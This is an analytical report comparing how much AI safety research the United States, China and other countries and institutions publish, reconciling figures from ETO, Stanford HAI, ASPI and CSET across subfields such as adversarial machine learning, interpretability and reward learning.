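Most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-authors. In those that do, China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest source of foreign co-authors in 2017 and stayed first in the years that followed (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The paper leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete.

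This result also depends on the definition. In the Scopus set, Azmi and colleagues found the strongest co-authorship links between the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. In bias research, *Whose fairness?* found 29 US–UK papers, 17 US–Canada papers, 14 US–Germany papers and 13 US–China papers. China is the leading partner in the broad field but not in these two narrower sets, where Chinese authors are less prominent overall.

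ETO's dataset of joint papers, which also feeds its online Country Activity Tracker dashboard, includes counts for AI safety. ETO counts a joint paper once for every pair of countries among its authors' affiliations. A paper from New York University, Oxford and Peking University counts once each for US–UK, US–China and China–UK, so adding up the pairs would count it three times.

The dataset leaves out any pair of countries with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year, because ETO considers such small numbers unreliable. Japan has about 155 AI safety articles a year, so another country would have to co-author about one in six of them for the pair to appear. The data therefore cover the largest partnerships, such as the one between the United States and China, better than collaboration among smaller producers.

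ETO's Almanac page for AI safety doesn't list the number of joint US–China papers, but other figures allow a rough estimate. In bias research, about 3% of American papers have a Chinese co-author. Across all of AI, researchers in the two countries wrote more than 46,000 papers together in a decade, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which used ETO data. If these were spread evenly over the decade, they would make up about a tenth of American AI articles. Applying these rates to America's 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 gives estimates of about 400 and 1,250 joint papers with China.

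These are guesses, and the real number could be higher. Stanford HAI counted 9,660 US–China collaborations on AI papers in 2021, five times as many as in 2010 and nearly three times the 3,560 US–UK collaborations that year.

Joint papers don't explain the American lead over China. If only half of the American safety articles had no foreign co-authors, a cautious reading of what Bucknall and colleagues found, those articles alone would earn the United States about 5,900 credits under fractional counting. China would have at most 6,772 credits, and only if none of its articles had a foreign co-author. For China to catch up, the United States would have to average less than 0.15 credits per joint paper, which would require about seven countries on each paper.

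China may no longer be America's largest partner in AI safety research. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications. They describe 2017 to 2021 as a peak in international collaboration, and 2022 to 2025 as a period of "strategic bifurcation", in which research networks were splitting along geopolitical lines. The ranking from Bucknall and colleagues ends around when this split began. The 2026 study covers all of AI, however, so safety research may have followed a different course.

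## Is China overtaking the United States

China is catching up quickly and may already publish more AI safety research each year than the United States. According to the latest figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory, China's yearly output grew 365% between 2019 and 2024, while American output grew 66%. The United States published more than three times as much as China in 2019, but at those rates its lead had almost disappeared by 2024. It is still well ahead in total output over the six years because it published so much more in the early ones.

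In Stanford HAI's count of conference papers, China had twice as many as the United States in 2025. This result is hard to reconcile with Stanford HAI's figures for earlier years, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

### Three releases, three American shares

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has published country shares for AI safety research three times, each for a different six-year period. The first set appeared in *The state of global AI safety research*, the second in *Still a drop in the bucket*, and the third on the current Almanac page. The worldwide total in the last row is an estimate based on the published shares.

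| Period | Articles worldwide | US share | China share | Europe share | US share of top-cited | China share of top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 19% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 18% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | – | 30% | 16% |

The rows aren't a proper time series, so they don't establish that the American share halved in two years while China's stayed the same. Neighbouring periods share five of their six years, so each new row replaces only one year's articles. The database behind the figures also changed partway through.

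ETO doesn't explain the first drop, from 40% to 30%. It mentions only a slight fall relative to European authors, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. Among top-cited articles, the American share fell 14 points while Europe's rose from 15% to 17%.

The share that the United States lost didn't go to China or Europe. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives about 12,000 American articles in the first period and 13,500 in the second. China's count rose from about 3,600 to 5,400, and Europe's from about 5,700 to 8,100. The three increases add up to about 5,700 articles, but the worldwide total rose by 15,000. The other 9,300 or so must have come from the rest of the world or have no recorded country.

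The rest of the world probably can't account for most of the additional articles. Even in the latest data, India, Canada, Australia and Japan have only about 5,900 articles combined for all six years. Most likely, many of the additional articles have no affiliation data, which lowers every country's share. China's output grew fast enough to make up for this, but American output didn't.

The United States had about 3.3 articles for every Chinese one in the first period, 2.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third, so China was gaining on the United States even while its own share stayed at 12%.

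### What the revised database changed

Some of that gain comes from changes in the data. In 2025, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* described a large revision of the Merged Academic Corpus (MAC), the database behind the Almanac. ETO built its own system for matching authors to organisations and countries, replacing affiliation data that came mostly from its sources. The new system added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected many existing ones. ETO also removed Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7% of MAC's publications as a result.

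The new affiliations can only raise a country's count, but the corrections can lower it. For example, a system that confuses Northeastern University in Boston with the one in Shenyang will credit some Chinese papers to the United States. The Emerging Technology Observatory warns that some publication counts fell for reasons like this. It found that the loss of Web of Science affected regions and fields fairly evenly and had little effect on overall figures.

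In the third release, which uses the revised database, the American count fell from about 13,500 articles for 2018–2023 to 11,829 for 2019–2024. American output was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the count, and only a change in the data can explain the fall.

Projecting the latest figures backwards gives a rough measure of the effect. The table below assumes that each country's output grew every year, including 2017 and 2018, at the percentage rate in the latest release.

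| Period | US articles, as published | US articles, projected | Chinese articles, as published | Chinese articles, projected | US articles per Chinese article, as published | US articles per Chinese article, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 12,000 | 9,700 | 3,600 | 3,700 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 2018–2023 | 13,500 | 10,700 | 5,400 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 2019–2024 | 11,829 | 11,829 | 6,772 | 6,772 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

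The projections for China are close to the figures ETO published at the time, but the American ones are about a fifth lower. For 2018–2023, the American shortfall is about 2,800 articles. The loss of Web of Science would explain only about 900 of them if it reduced AI safety counts by the same proportion as everything else. Corrected affiliations probably explain much of the rest.

On these estimates, a little over half of the apparent narrowing between the first and third releases reflects faster Chinese growth, and the rest comes from the revision. This split is uncertain because the published shares are rounded and the calculation assumes steady growth.

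If the corrections by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) are right, the earlier releases overstated the American lead. The latest release may instead understate it, if the new database is missing affiliations for some American articles. The first explanation is more likely because ETO says its new system performs better than the old data, although it gives no accuracy figures specific to AI safety.

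### How close was China in 2024?

Growth rates within the latest release are a better guide than comparisons between releases, since they come from one version of the database. Growth of 66% means that American output in 2024 was 1.66 times its level in 2019. Spread evenly over five years, that is growth of about 10.7% a year:

1.66^(1/5) ≈ 1.107

The six yearly counts must also add up to 11,829:

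2019 output × (1 + 1.107 + 1.107² + 1.107³ + 1.107⁴ + 1.107⁵) = 2019 output × 7.85 = 11,829

This gives about 1,500 American articles in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024. The same calculation for China, with growth of 36% a year, gives about 460 in 2019 and 2,130 in 2024. By these estimates, the United States published 3.3 times as many articles as China in 2019 and about 1.2 times as many in 2024.

The table applies the method to all ten of the largest producers, using growth rates from the Emerging Technology Observatory.

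| Country | Growth, 2019–2024 | Estimated articles in 2019 | Estimated articles in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 1,510 | 2,500 |
| China | 365% | 460 | 2,130 |
| India | 1,481% | 65 | 1,020 |
| Germany | 139% | 270 | 640 |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 270 | 590 |
| Canada | 137% | 150 | 370 |
| Australia | 177% | 110 | 310 |
| Italy | 176% | 100 | 270 |
| France | 109% | 130 | 270 |
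| Japan | 130% | 100 | 230 |

Research output grew more slowly in the United States than in any other country in the table, so the American position has weakened against Europe and Canada as well as China. Among these ten countries, the American share fell from about 48% in 2019 to 30% in 2024, while China's rose from 14% to 26%.

India's output grew fastest, mainly because it started from so few articles. Even so, India probably published more articles than Germany or the United Kingdom in 2024, although it published fewer than either over the six years.

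On these estimates, the ten countries' combined output grew by about 160%. Worldwide output grew by 315% according to ETO's first release and 312% according to its second. Unless worldwide growth slowed sharply, much of the recent increase must again have come from smaller producers or from articles with no recorded country. If many of those articles are Chinese or American, the true ratio between the two countries' output could be quite different.

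#### If growth wasn't steady

Output rarely grows by the same percentage every year, and ETO noted an especially big jump worldwide in 2023. Each country's total and growth rate are fixed, but its yearly figures depend on how its growth was spread between 2019 and 2024.

| Path of growth in both countries | US articles in 2024 | Chinese articles in 2024 | US articles per Chinese article |
|---|---|---|---|
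| Same number of extra articles each year | 2,460 | 1,860 | 1.3 |
| Same percentage each year | 2,500 | 2,130 | 1.2 |
| No growth until 2022, then equal percentage growth in 2023 and 2024 | 2,830 | 2,910 | 0.97 |

China is slightly ahead in the last row. That path is unrealistically extreme, since both countries' output presumably grew somewhat before 2023, but a late jump would move the ratio toward China. The two countries were probably close in 2024, with the United States more likely ahead.

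If both countries' article counts had kept growing at their steady rates for one more year, China would have overtaken the United States in 2025, with about 2,900 articles to 2,770. This is only an extrapolation to show how small the remaining gap is, and growth of 36% a year can't continue for long.

A change like this takes years to show up in six-year totals. At the same rates, China's total would not pass the US total until 2022–2027. ETO released its data for 2024 in August 2026, so on that schedule the change would appear in the headline figures in 2029, four years after it happened.

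Research on autonomy suggests that multi-year totals can hide a change in which country leads. The two countries' shares for 2019 to 2024 are almost equal, but Chinese output grew 268% and American output 28%, according to ETO. If growth was steady, the United States would have published about 1.8 times as much as China in 2019, and China about 1.6 times as much as the United States in 2024. AI safety research seems to be following the same course a few years later.

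#### What the growth figures leave out

ETO counts only English-language articles, so some of the 365% growth may come from Chinese researchers moving from Chinese-language journals to international ones rather than doing more research. This shift is unlikely to explain most of the growth.

ETO also warns that its newest data are the least complete. Missing articles from 2024 would lower both countries' growth rates. The ratio between them would change only if one country's articles take longer to reach the database. Chinese articles may well take longer, because ETO has lost access to many journals published in China.

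China has also gained on the United States in top-cited articles, though by less than in all articles. In the first release, the United States had 2.9 top-cited articles for every Chinese one, compared with 3.3 for all articles. It now has about 1.8, almost the same as its ratio for all articles. China no longer does relatively better in top-cited articles than in volume, possibly because rapid growth brought in many articles that attract less attention. The database revision may also have affected the two measures differently.

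### A sudden reversal at six conferences

Stanford HAI counted responsible AI papers at six conferences. In its count, the United States led China by 788 papers to 322 in 2024, and China led by 812 to 394 in 2025. The total rose from 1,278 to 1,521.

On these figures, China's count grew by 152% in a year and the American count fell by exactly half. The number of papers with no American author would have risen from 490 to 1,127. Stanford HAI calls the reversal "sharp" but says it is consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall.

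China's overall lead in AI publications doesn't explain the reversal, because China already held that lead in 2024, when the United States had more than twice as many responsible AI papers at these conferences.

The previous edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index adds more years to the comparison. It reported 3,158 American papers and 1,100 Chinese ones for 2019 to 2024, including 669 and 268 for 2024 alone. Subtracting the 2024 papers gives the totals for 2019 to 2023 in the first row below.

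| Year and edition | All papers | US papers | US share of all papers | Chinese papers | Chinese share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 (2025 edition) | 3,150 | 2,489 | 79% | 832 | 26% |
| 2024 (2025 edition) | 1,278 | 669 | 52% | 268 | 21% |
| 2024 (2026 edition) | 1,278 | 788 | 62% | 322 | 25% |
| 2025 (2026 edition) | 1,521 | 394 | 26% | 812 | 53% |

China's share was between 21% and 26% until 2024 and then doubled in one year. The American share was already falling, from 79% to either 52% or 62%. This is also odd, because the 2025 edition describes the geographic distribution since 2019 as "relatively consistent". The 79% looks high too, since American authors are on 56% of the papers in the bias research that *Whose fairness?* covers.

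The two editions give different figures for 2024. The newer one has 18% more American papers and 20% more Chinese papers, but the same total number of papers. Stanford HAI gives the new figures without mentioning the old ones, and it refers readers to a chart that instead maps totals for 2019 to 2025.

Better affiliation data could explain the increase, or Stanford HAI may now count a paper once for each topic it covers. In 2024, the 1,278 papers had 1,470 topic entries, 15% more, which would account for most of the difference. Either way, the revision raised both countries' counts by about the same proportion, so it can't have caused the reversal.

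The separate listing of Hong Kong doesn't explain it either. Stanford HAI gives Hong Kong 98 papers for 2025, and its 2025 edition gives 46 for 2024. Even if none of these papers were already counted for China, adding them to the Chinese figures would only slightly increase China's lead in 2025 and would leave the United States well ahead in 2024.

### Can the 2025 figures be right?

There is some evidence of a real shift. Singapore's count rose from 39 in 2024 to 112 in 2025, and Hong Kong's more than doubled, while Germany's fell from 80 to 68. The 2024 figures come from the older edition, whose counts seem to be about a fifth lower, but after adjusting for this, Singapore's count still more than doubled and Hong Kong's rose by about three-quarters. Researchers in both places often work with colleagues in mainland China, so their counts would probably rise if Chinese output did. ETO's growth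 rates also suggest China was about to take the lead.

But ETO's rates point to rising American output and a narrow Chinese lead in 2025, not a two-to-one lead. It is hard to see why American researchers would suddenly publish half as many of these papers. A decline in a topic popular in the United States can't explain such a drop, because all four of Stanford HAI's topics grew in 2025, including fairness and bias, by 13%.

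Changes in the mix of conferences don't explain much of the rise in China's count. At AAAI, one of the six conferences, responsible AI fell from about 13% of accepted papers to 8%. AAAI usually attracts many Chinese authors, so this drop would probably have held China's count down.

Missing affiliations also seem unlikely to be the main cause. If Stanford HAI had lost the affiliations of many American authors, that would have lowered the American count but not raised China's by 490.

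Someone may have swapped the two countries' 2025 figures. If so, the United States would have gone from 788 papers to 812, a rise of 3%, and China from 322 to 394, a rise of 22%. Both changes would look ordinary next to the 19% rise in papers overall.

However, a simple labelling mistake in the bar chart wouldn't explain why Stanford HAI's map of each country's total for 2019 to 2025 also seems to use the lower American figure for 2025. The highest band on the map ends at 3,900. The older edition's American total of 3,158, plus the 119 papers that the newer edition added for 2024 and 394 for 2025, comes to 3,671, which fits within that band. With 812 for 2025, the total would be 4,089, which is too high.

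There could still be a mistake in the data behind both the chart and the map. For instance, if code swapped the two countries for 2025, the chart and the map would show the same wrong number. The data for earlier years could also be wrong. If Stanford HAI's affiliation data used to favour American organisations and then improved, China's true share before 2025 would have been higher than reported, and the shift would have been more gradual.

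The published figures don't show which of these explanations is correct. The least likely is that the counts for both years are accurate and American output halved. It is more plausible that China gained on the United States in 2025 and that an error or a change in the data greatly exaggerated the gain. China may have led at these conferences in 2025, but the two-to-one margin shouldn't be quoted as fact without further checks.

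Such a check would be quick, because Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) comes with public data for its charts and the conference papers list author affiliations. Someone could draw 100 responsible AI papers at random from 2025 and read the affiliations by hand. About 53 would have a Chinese affiliation and 26 an American one if Stanford HAI's figures are right, or the reverse if the countries were swapped, and a sample of 100 is large enough to tell the difference. A second sample from 2024 would show whether the earlier figures were sound. Comparing the two countries' shares of all papers at the six conferences would also help, because a real jump in Chinese responsible AI papers would probably be part of a wider rise in Chinese papers there.

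## Does the ranking differ between robustness, interpretability and alignment?

The ranking differs at least for robustness. The United States leads in AI safety research as a whole, but China publishes about 50% more than the United States on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The evidence on interpretability and alignment is much more limited. The most detailed comparison by country, from 2022, put the United States first in both interpretability and reward learning, a field related to alignment.

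A national total can hide differences like these. Suppose that two invented countries publish the following numbers of papers.

| | Robustness | Interpretability | Alignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland | 800 | 100 | 50 | 950 |
| Sudland | 300 | 150 | 200 | 650 |

Norland leads the total by 300 papers because it publishes so much on robustness, but Sudland publishes four times as much as Norland on alignment. Without the robustness papers, Sudland would lead by 350 to 150.

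### China leads in adversarial machine learning

ETO added adversarial machine learning to its Research Almanac in 2026. In one well-known adversarial attack, small stickers on a stop sign make a vision system read it as a speed limit sign. The figures below come from ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* page and cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024.

| Country | Articles | Share of world | Growth, 2019–2024 | Top-cited articles | Share of top-cited | Top-cited as % of own articles |
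|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 27% | 105% | 1,084 | 32% | 12.1% |
| United States | 6,064 | 18% | −9% | 854 | 26% | 14.1% |
| India | 3,848 | 12% | 395% | 181 | 5% | 4.7% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 4% | 23% | 218 | 7% | 15.5% |
| Australia | 1,013 | 3% | 89% | 201 | 6% | 19.8% |
| South Korea | 930 | 3% | 64% | 102 | 3% | 11.0% |
| Germany | 905 | 3% | −13% | 136 | 4% | 15.0% |
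| Canada | 867 | 3% | 42% | 110 | 3% | 12.7% |
| Japan | 710 | 2% | 12% | 102 or fewer | – | 14.4% or less |
| Singapore | 641 | 2% | 119% | 139 | 4% | 21.7% |
| Saudi Arabia | 641 or fewer | – | – | 132 | 4% | 20.6% or more |

China has 1.5 times as many articles as the United States but only 1.3 times as many top-cited ones. American top-cited articles average 226 citations, against 129 for Chinese ones. Outside the top-cited group, the two countries are almost level, at about 13 and 12 citations per article, so the American advantage in citations comes from a fairly small number of papers.

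India ranks third by number of articles but fifth by number of top-cited articles. More than a fifth of the articles from Singapore and Saudi Arabia are top-cited, although whole counting probably inflates both countries' shares.

American output fell slightly over the period while China's doubled. If each country's output changed at its own constant annual rate, China and the United States each published a little over 1,000 articles in 2019. In 2024, China would have published about 2,080, India about 1,240 and the United States about 960. American output on AI safety overall grew 66% over the same years, so most of that growth probably came from other topics.

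China leads in adversarial machine learning because it publishes so much AI research, and because the topic's share of AI articles is only slightly higher in America. Adversarial machine learning makes up 2.0% of China's AI articles and 2.3% of America's, whereas AI safety as a whole makes up 1.5% and 4.5%.

### How does this fit with the American lead in safety?

China has 8,984 articles on adversarial machine learning but only 6,772 in ETO's AI safety total, so at least 2,200 of the adversarial articles fall outside that total.

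The AI safety classifier may miss a lot of robustness work, and the adversarial topic may include research that has little to do with safety. Generative adversarial networks, for example, produce images by training two networks against each other, and a classifier could easily include papers on them because of the name. Image researchers have since largely moved to other methods, which would fit the falling American and German counts. ETO also lists the State Grid Corporation of China among the ten companies with the most articles, so the topic may include applied work on protecting infrastructure.

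The United States leads China by 1.75 to 1 in all AI safety articles, but a strong Chinese position in robustness could hide a larger American lead in the rest of the field. If a quarter of each country's adversarial articles are also in its safety total, the American lead in the remaining safety articles is about 2.3 to 1. If half are, it is 3.9 to 1. These ratios are only illustrations, because the overlap could differ between countries.

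Adversarial machine learning also leaves out much of the robustness research on accidental failures, such as a driving system trained on dry roads failing in snow. Country rankings for that research are hard to find.

### A partial check from Australia

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) covers a similar subject, "adversarial AI", in its Critical Technology Tracker, which ranks countries by their papers among the 10% most cited over five years. In the 2026 update, which covers 2021 to 2025, China led in 69 of 74 technologies. ASPI's summary of the update doesn't name the leader in adversarial AI, but China is the most likely one given that count.

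An earlier ASPI analysis, covering papers from 2018 to 2022, allows a better comparison. ASPI (2023) found that the three members of the AUKUS security pact (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States) together led the world in adversarial AI. It presented this as a case where combining the three countries changed the ranking, which suggests that China was ahead of each of them individually. This fits well with ETO's data, in which the three countries have 1,273 top-cited articles between them and China has 1,084, although the AUKUS total counts some joint papers more than once.

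Australia's position is also consistent between ASPI and ETO. Capital Brief's *China dominates in technology research as ASPI urges governments to partner* lists adversarial AI among the seven technologies in which Australia ranked in the top five in ASPI's previous update. ASPI has since reported that Australia lost its top-five place in one of the seven, hydrogen and ammonia for power, and gained places in two other technologies. Australia should therefore still be in the top five for adversarial AI, and ETO ranks it fourth by top-cited articles.

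### Interpretability has two very different literatures

Much of the older explainability research aims to give people a reason for a particular output. Stanford HAI gives the example of a fraud-detection tool that lists the main factors behind each alert. Mechanistic interpretability instead studies the computations inside a model. A typical finding is that parts of a language model, called "induction heads", detect a repeated pattern in a text and continue it.

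The boundary between mechanistic interpretability and other interpretability research isn't sharp. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces attempts to understand the internals of neural networks back several decades. Researchers in computer vision and language processing worked separately on similar questions before "mechanistic interpretability" became a common label. Still, a country could publish thousands of papers on explaining medical or credit-scoring systems while doing little work on the internals of language models.

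There appears to be no recent count by country of research on those internals, and searching for the field's name wouldn't produce a good one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" returned only 23 publications in 2024, up from nine in 2023, which is too few for a useful comparison between countries. Databases of formal publications may also miss much of the field, since Barez and colleagues cite enough work without peer review to give it its own colour in their overview of methods.

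Author lists offer some indirect evidence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has authors mostly at American and British organisations, including Anthropic, MIT, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, with others at Tel Aviv University and the University of Melbourne. Barez and colleagues are more spread out, with several in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Israel and a few in Germany, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Neither paper has an author at an organisation in China or India.

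This is good evidence that groups in the United States and the United Kingdom help set the field's agenda, but it can't support a ranking, because people who organise papers like these usually invite colleagues they already know. Researchers in Beijing could publish hundreds of papers on language-model internals without appearing on either list.

### Alignment has no good country count

The evidence on alignment is weaker still. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares companies with academic institutions from January 2020 to March 2025, splitting credit for joint papers. Companies produced 255 papers on safety and reliability, about 20% of their generative AI research, and academic institutions produced 438, about 14% of theirs. The company papers concentrate on alignment and on testing and evaluation.

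This pattern might favour the United States in alignment, since many of the leading AI companies are American. But the comparison is between types of institution, not countries.

The Scopus search by Azmi and colleagues, in which the United Kingdom came second, may be somewhat closer to alignment than ETO's broad count. But it also includes a lot of policy and philosophy, so it can't be used as a count of alignment papers.

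Public data would allow a much better estimate. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* links to each of the conference papers it classifies, including 657 on interpretability and 457 on alignment training. Reading the affiliations on a random 200 papers from each group would give national shares to within about seven percentage points. These samples would still leave out the preprints and blog posts in which much alignment research appears.

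The country ranking for bias research is very different from the one for adversarial machine learning. In *Whose fairness?*, the United States has more than six times as many papers as China, and American first authors account for 48.7% of the papers. *Whose fairness?* also found a weak-to-moderate statistical association between a paper's country and which of five areas of bias research it belonged to.

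### What CSET found in 2022

The fullest comparison across subfields, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), is now several years old. It was written for CSET, ETO's parent centre, and covers robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, a system works out what its goal should be from people's behaviour or feedback, so nobody has to write the goal down exactly.

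They used CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters by how they cite one another. A paper on adversarial examples will usually cite other papers on adversarial examples, so it can end up in the right cluster even if its abstract contains none of the expected keywords.

To find the relevant clusters, Toner and Acharya started with the 42 in which at least 5% of papers contained a safety keyword and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from those 13 and dropped every cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers.

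| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, corrupted training data and hidden "backdoors" | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
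| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots learning from people, mostly from demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour, and learning from human feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The main text and the appendix give different figures for two of the clusters. Using the lower figures, about 63% of the reward-learning papers were relevant, compared with 92% for robustness and 84% for interpretability. These estimates have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

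The United States led in all three areas. In robustness, American and Chinese output both grew quickly between 2018 and 2020, but the United States remained clearly ahead. In interpretability, the European Union was a close second and China was much further behind. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's data protection law may have encouraged European work, because it includes provisions on a person's right to have an organisation explain how it has processed their data. The EU was also second in reward learning, though its output had grown little recently, and China had risen to third.

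The charts behind these results combine most countries into regions, so they don't show Germany or France separately. One advantage over the Almanac is that the underlying data included Chinese-language papers. Toner and Acharya also searched with Chinese translations of their keywords and found no additional clusters.

The robustness result is hard to reconcile with the Almanac, which implies that the two countries were already about level in 2019. The two sources probably disagree because they cover different research. CSET's three robustness clusters contained 6,154 papers, while ETO's adversarial topic has about 33,000 articles for six years. ETO has also revised its affiliation data since 2022. China has probably moved ahead in this area, but the two sources don't reliably show when.

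The interpretability result mainly concerns the older literature. Toner and Acharya left out a cluster of 548 papers because only about 16% of them seemed relevant, but that cluster included work on how neural networks represent language, which is much closer to today's research on language-model internals. The reward-learning clusters are an equally poor guide to current alignment research because so many of their papers are about robots. Toner and Acharya also thought reward learning was an awkward fit for AI safety.

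### Europe in the trustworthy-AI clusters

ETO later used the same map to examine 18 clusters that CSET's Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco had identified as rich in research on trustworthy AI. The clusters contained about 30,000 articles published over five years, on subjects including privacy, explainability, robustness and fairness. According to ETO's undated *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2*, the United States and China led overall, and at least one European country was among the top three producers in 13 of the 18 clusters.

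This supports the earlier finding that Europe is stronger in some subfields than in others. But a third-place ranking can still be far behind the top two, and the 13 clusters include some on privacy and fairness as well as some closer to alignment.

The table below gives the leading countries for each subfield and marks the gaps.

| Subfield | Leading countries | Period | Source | Strength of evidence |
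|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | China, United States, India | 2019–2024 | ETO | Fairly strong for the order, but the topic may include work unrelated to safety |
| Robustness to accidental failures | None found | – | – | Gap |
| Explainability and older interpretability | United States, with the EU close behind | Up to about 2020 | Toner and Acharya | Moderate for its time, weak for today |
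| Internals of language models | None found; the United States and United Kingdom are prominent in author lists | 2025–2026 | Sharkey and colleagues, Barez and colleagues | Indirect only |
| Reward learning | United States, EU, China | Up to about 2020 | Toner and Acharya | Weak as a guide to alignment |
| Alignment of language models | None found | – | – | Gap |
| Bias | United States, then the United Kingdom or China | Published 2026 | *Whose fairness?* | Strong for first place, weak for second |
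| Trustworthy AI (18 clusters) | United States and China, with Europe often in the top three | Five years, undated | ETO | Weak for any single subfield |

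## Which institutions produce the research, and where are they?

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh published more AI safety articles than any other organisation from 2019 to 2024, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences came next, but seven of the ten largest producers were American. Narrower selections of papers produce very different lists. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in ETO's top ten even among companies, but they rank near the top in selections limited to papers that people in the field treat as essential.

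### The largest producers

The table combines ETO's rankings by all articles and by top-cited articles. ETO lists only ten organisations in each ranking, so some entries are upper or lower limits.

| Organisation | Country | Articles | Citations per article | Top-cited articles | Top-cited as % of own articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | United States | 646 | 90.3 | 126 | 19.5% |
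| Tsinghua University | China | 588 | 56.5 | 145 | 24.7% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | 494 | 50.9 | 83 | 16.8% |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | United States | 452 | 73.5 | 86 | 19.0% |
| Stanford University | United States | 445 | 71.1 | 93 | 20.9% |
| University of California, Berkeley | United States | 412 | 84.4 | 87 | 21.1% |
| Google | United States | 363 | 199.5 | 119 | 32.8% |
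| Georgia Institute of Technology | United States | 358 | 53.0 | 73 or fewer | 20.4% or less |
| Technical University of Munich | Germany | 340 | 27.5 | 73 or fewer | 21.5% or less |
| Microsoft | United States | 326 | 99.7 | 86 | 26.4% |
| Nanyang Technological University | Singapore | 326 or fewer | – | 75 | 23.0% or more |
| University of Washington | United States | 326 or fewer | – | 73 | 22.4% or more |

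The row for Google is an inference, because the name is missing from the text of ETO's tables, but there is little doubt about it. The row belongs to an American company with more safety articles than Microsoft, IBM, Amazon or Meta, and ETO named Google among the three biggest producers in its previous release.

No organisation dominates the field. The ten that produce the most AI safety articles account for at most 8% of the world's total, and the ten that produce the most top-cited articles account for at most about 17% of those. The true shares are lower because a paper with authors at both Stanford and Google counts twice.

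In smaller countries, a single institution contributes to a larger share of the research. The Technical University of Munich contributed to 13% of Germany's articles, and Nanyang Technological University contributed to 45% of Singapore's top-cited articles. Carnegie Mellon contributed to about 5% of American articles.

Tsinghua has the most top-cited articles, but they average 163 citations, compared with 366 for Carnegie Mellon's and 540 for Google's. A third of Google's articles are in the top-cited group, and they receive about 89% of its citations. The gaps are much smaller among the remaining articles, which average about 33 citations at Google, 24 at Carnegie Mellon and 22 at Tsinghua.

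The ranking also depends on what counts as one organisation. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a national body with many research institutes, while ETO lists Berkeley separately from the other University of California campuses. Combining those campuses could well put the University of California first.

Chinese institutions have risen quickly in successive data releases from the Emerging Technology Observatory. Google produced the most top-cited articles in the data for 2017 to 2022, followed by Stanford and MIT. Carnegie Mellon led the next release, and Tsinghua leads the current one. By total articles, Tsinghua ranked fifth for 2018 to 2023, when it was the only organisation in the top ten from outside the United States, and it now ranks second.

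Some of these changes may come from ETO's new system for matching authors to organisations. The new system could also explain Google's fall from the top three to seventh if, for instance, it counts some of the company's offices or subsidiaries separately.

### Companies

| Company | Country | AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | United States | 363 | 199.5 |
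| Microsoft | United States | 326 | 99.7 |
| IBM | United States | 241 | 45.0 |
| Amazon | United States | 194 | 59.0 |
| Tencent | China | 162 | 73.6 |
| Alibaba | China | 125 | 77.9 |
| Meta | United States | 124 | 70.5 |
| Robert Bosch | Germany | 93 | 59.6 |
| Nvidia | United States | 83 | 61.2 |
| Baidu | China | 76 | 63.1 |

The three Chinese companies have 363 articles between them, the same as Google alone. The six American companies have 1,331 articles. Even without those 1,331, the United States would lead China by about 10,500 to 6,772.

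OpenAI and Anthropic are outside the top ten, which ends with Baidu, so each must have 76 articles or fewer. The *Timeline of AI safety* says that several former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so it could publish in only four of the six years. Both companies also concentrate on large models, whereas ETO's broad definition includes research on robustness and explainability in all kinds of AI systems, so a manufacturer like Bosch can do well.

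### What changes at the main machine-learning conferences?

The 2026 study that found 744 safety papers at three conferences in 2025 uses a narrower definition. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025.

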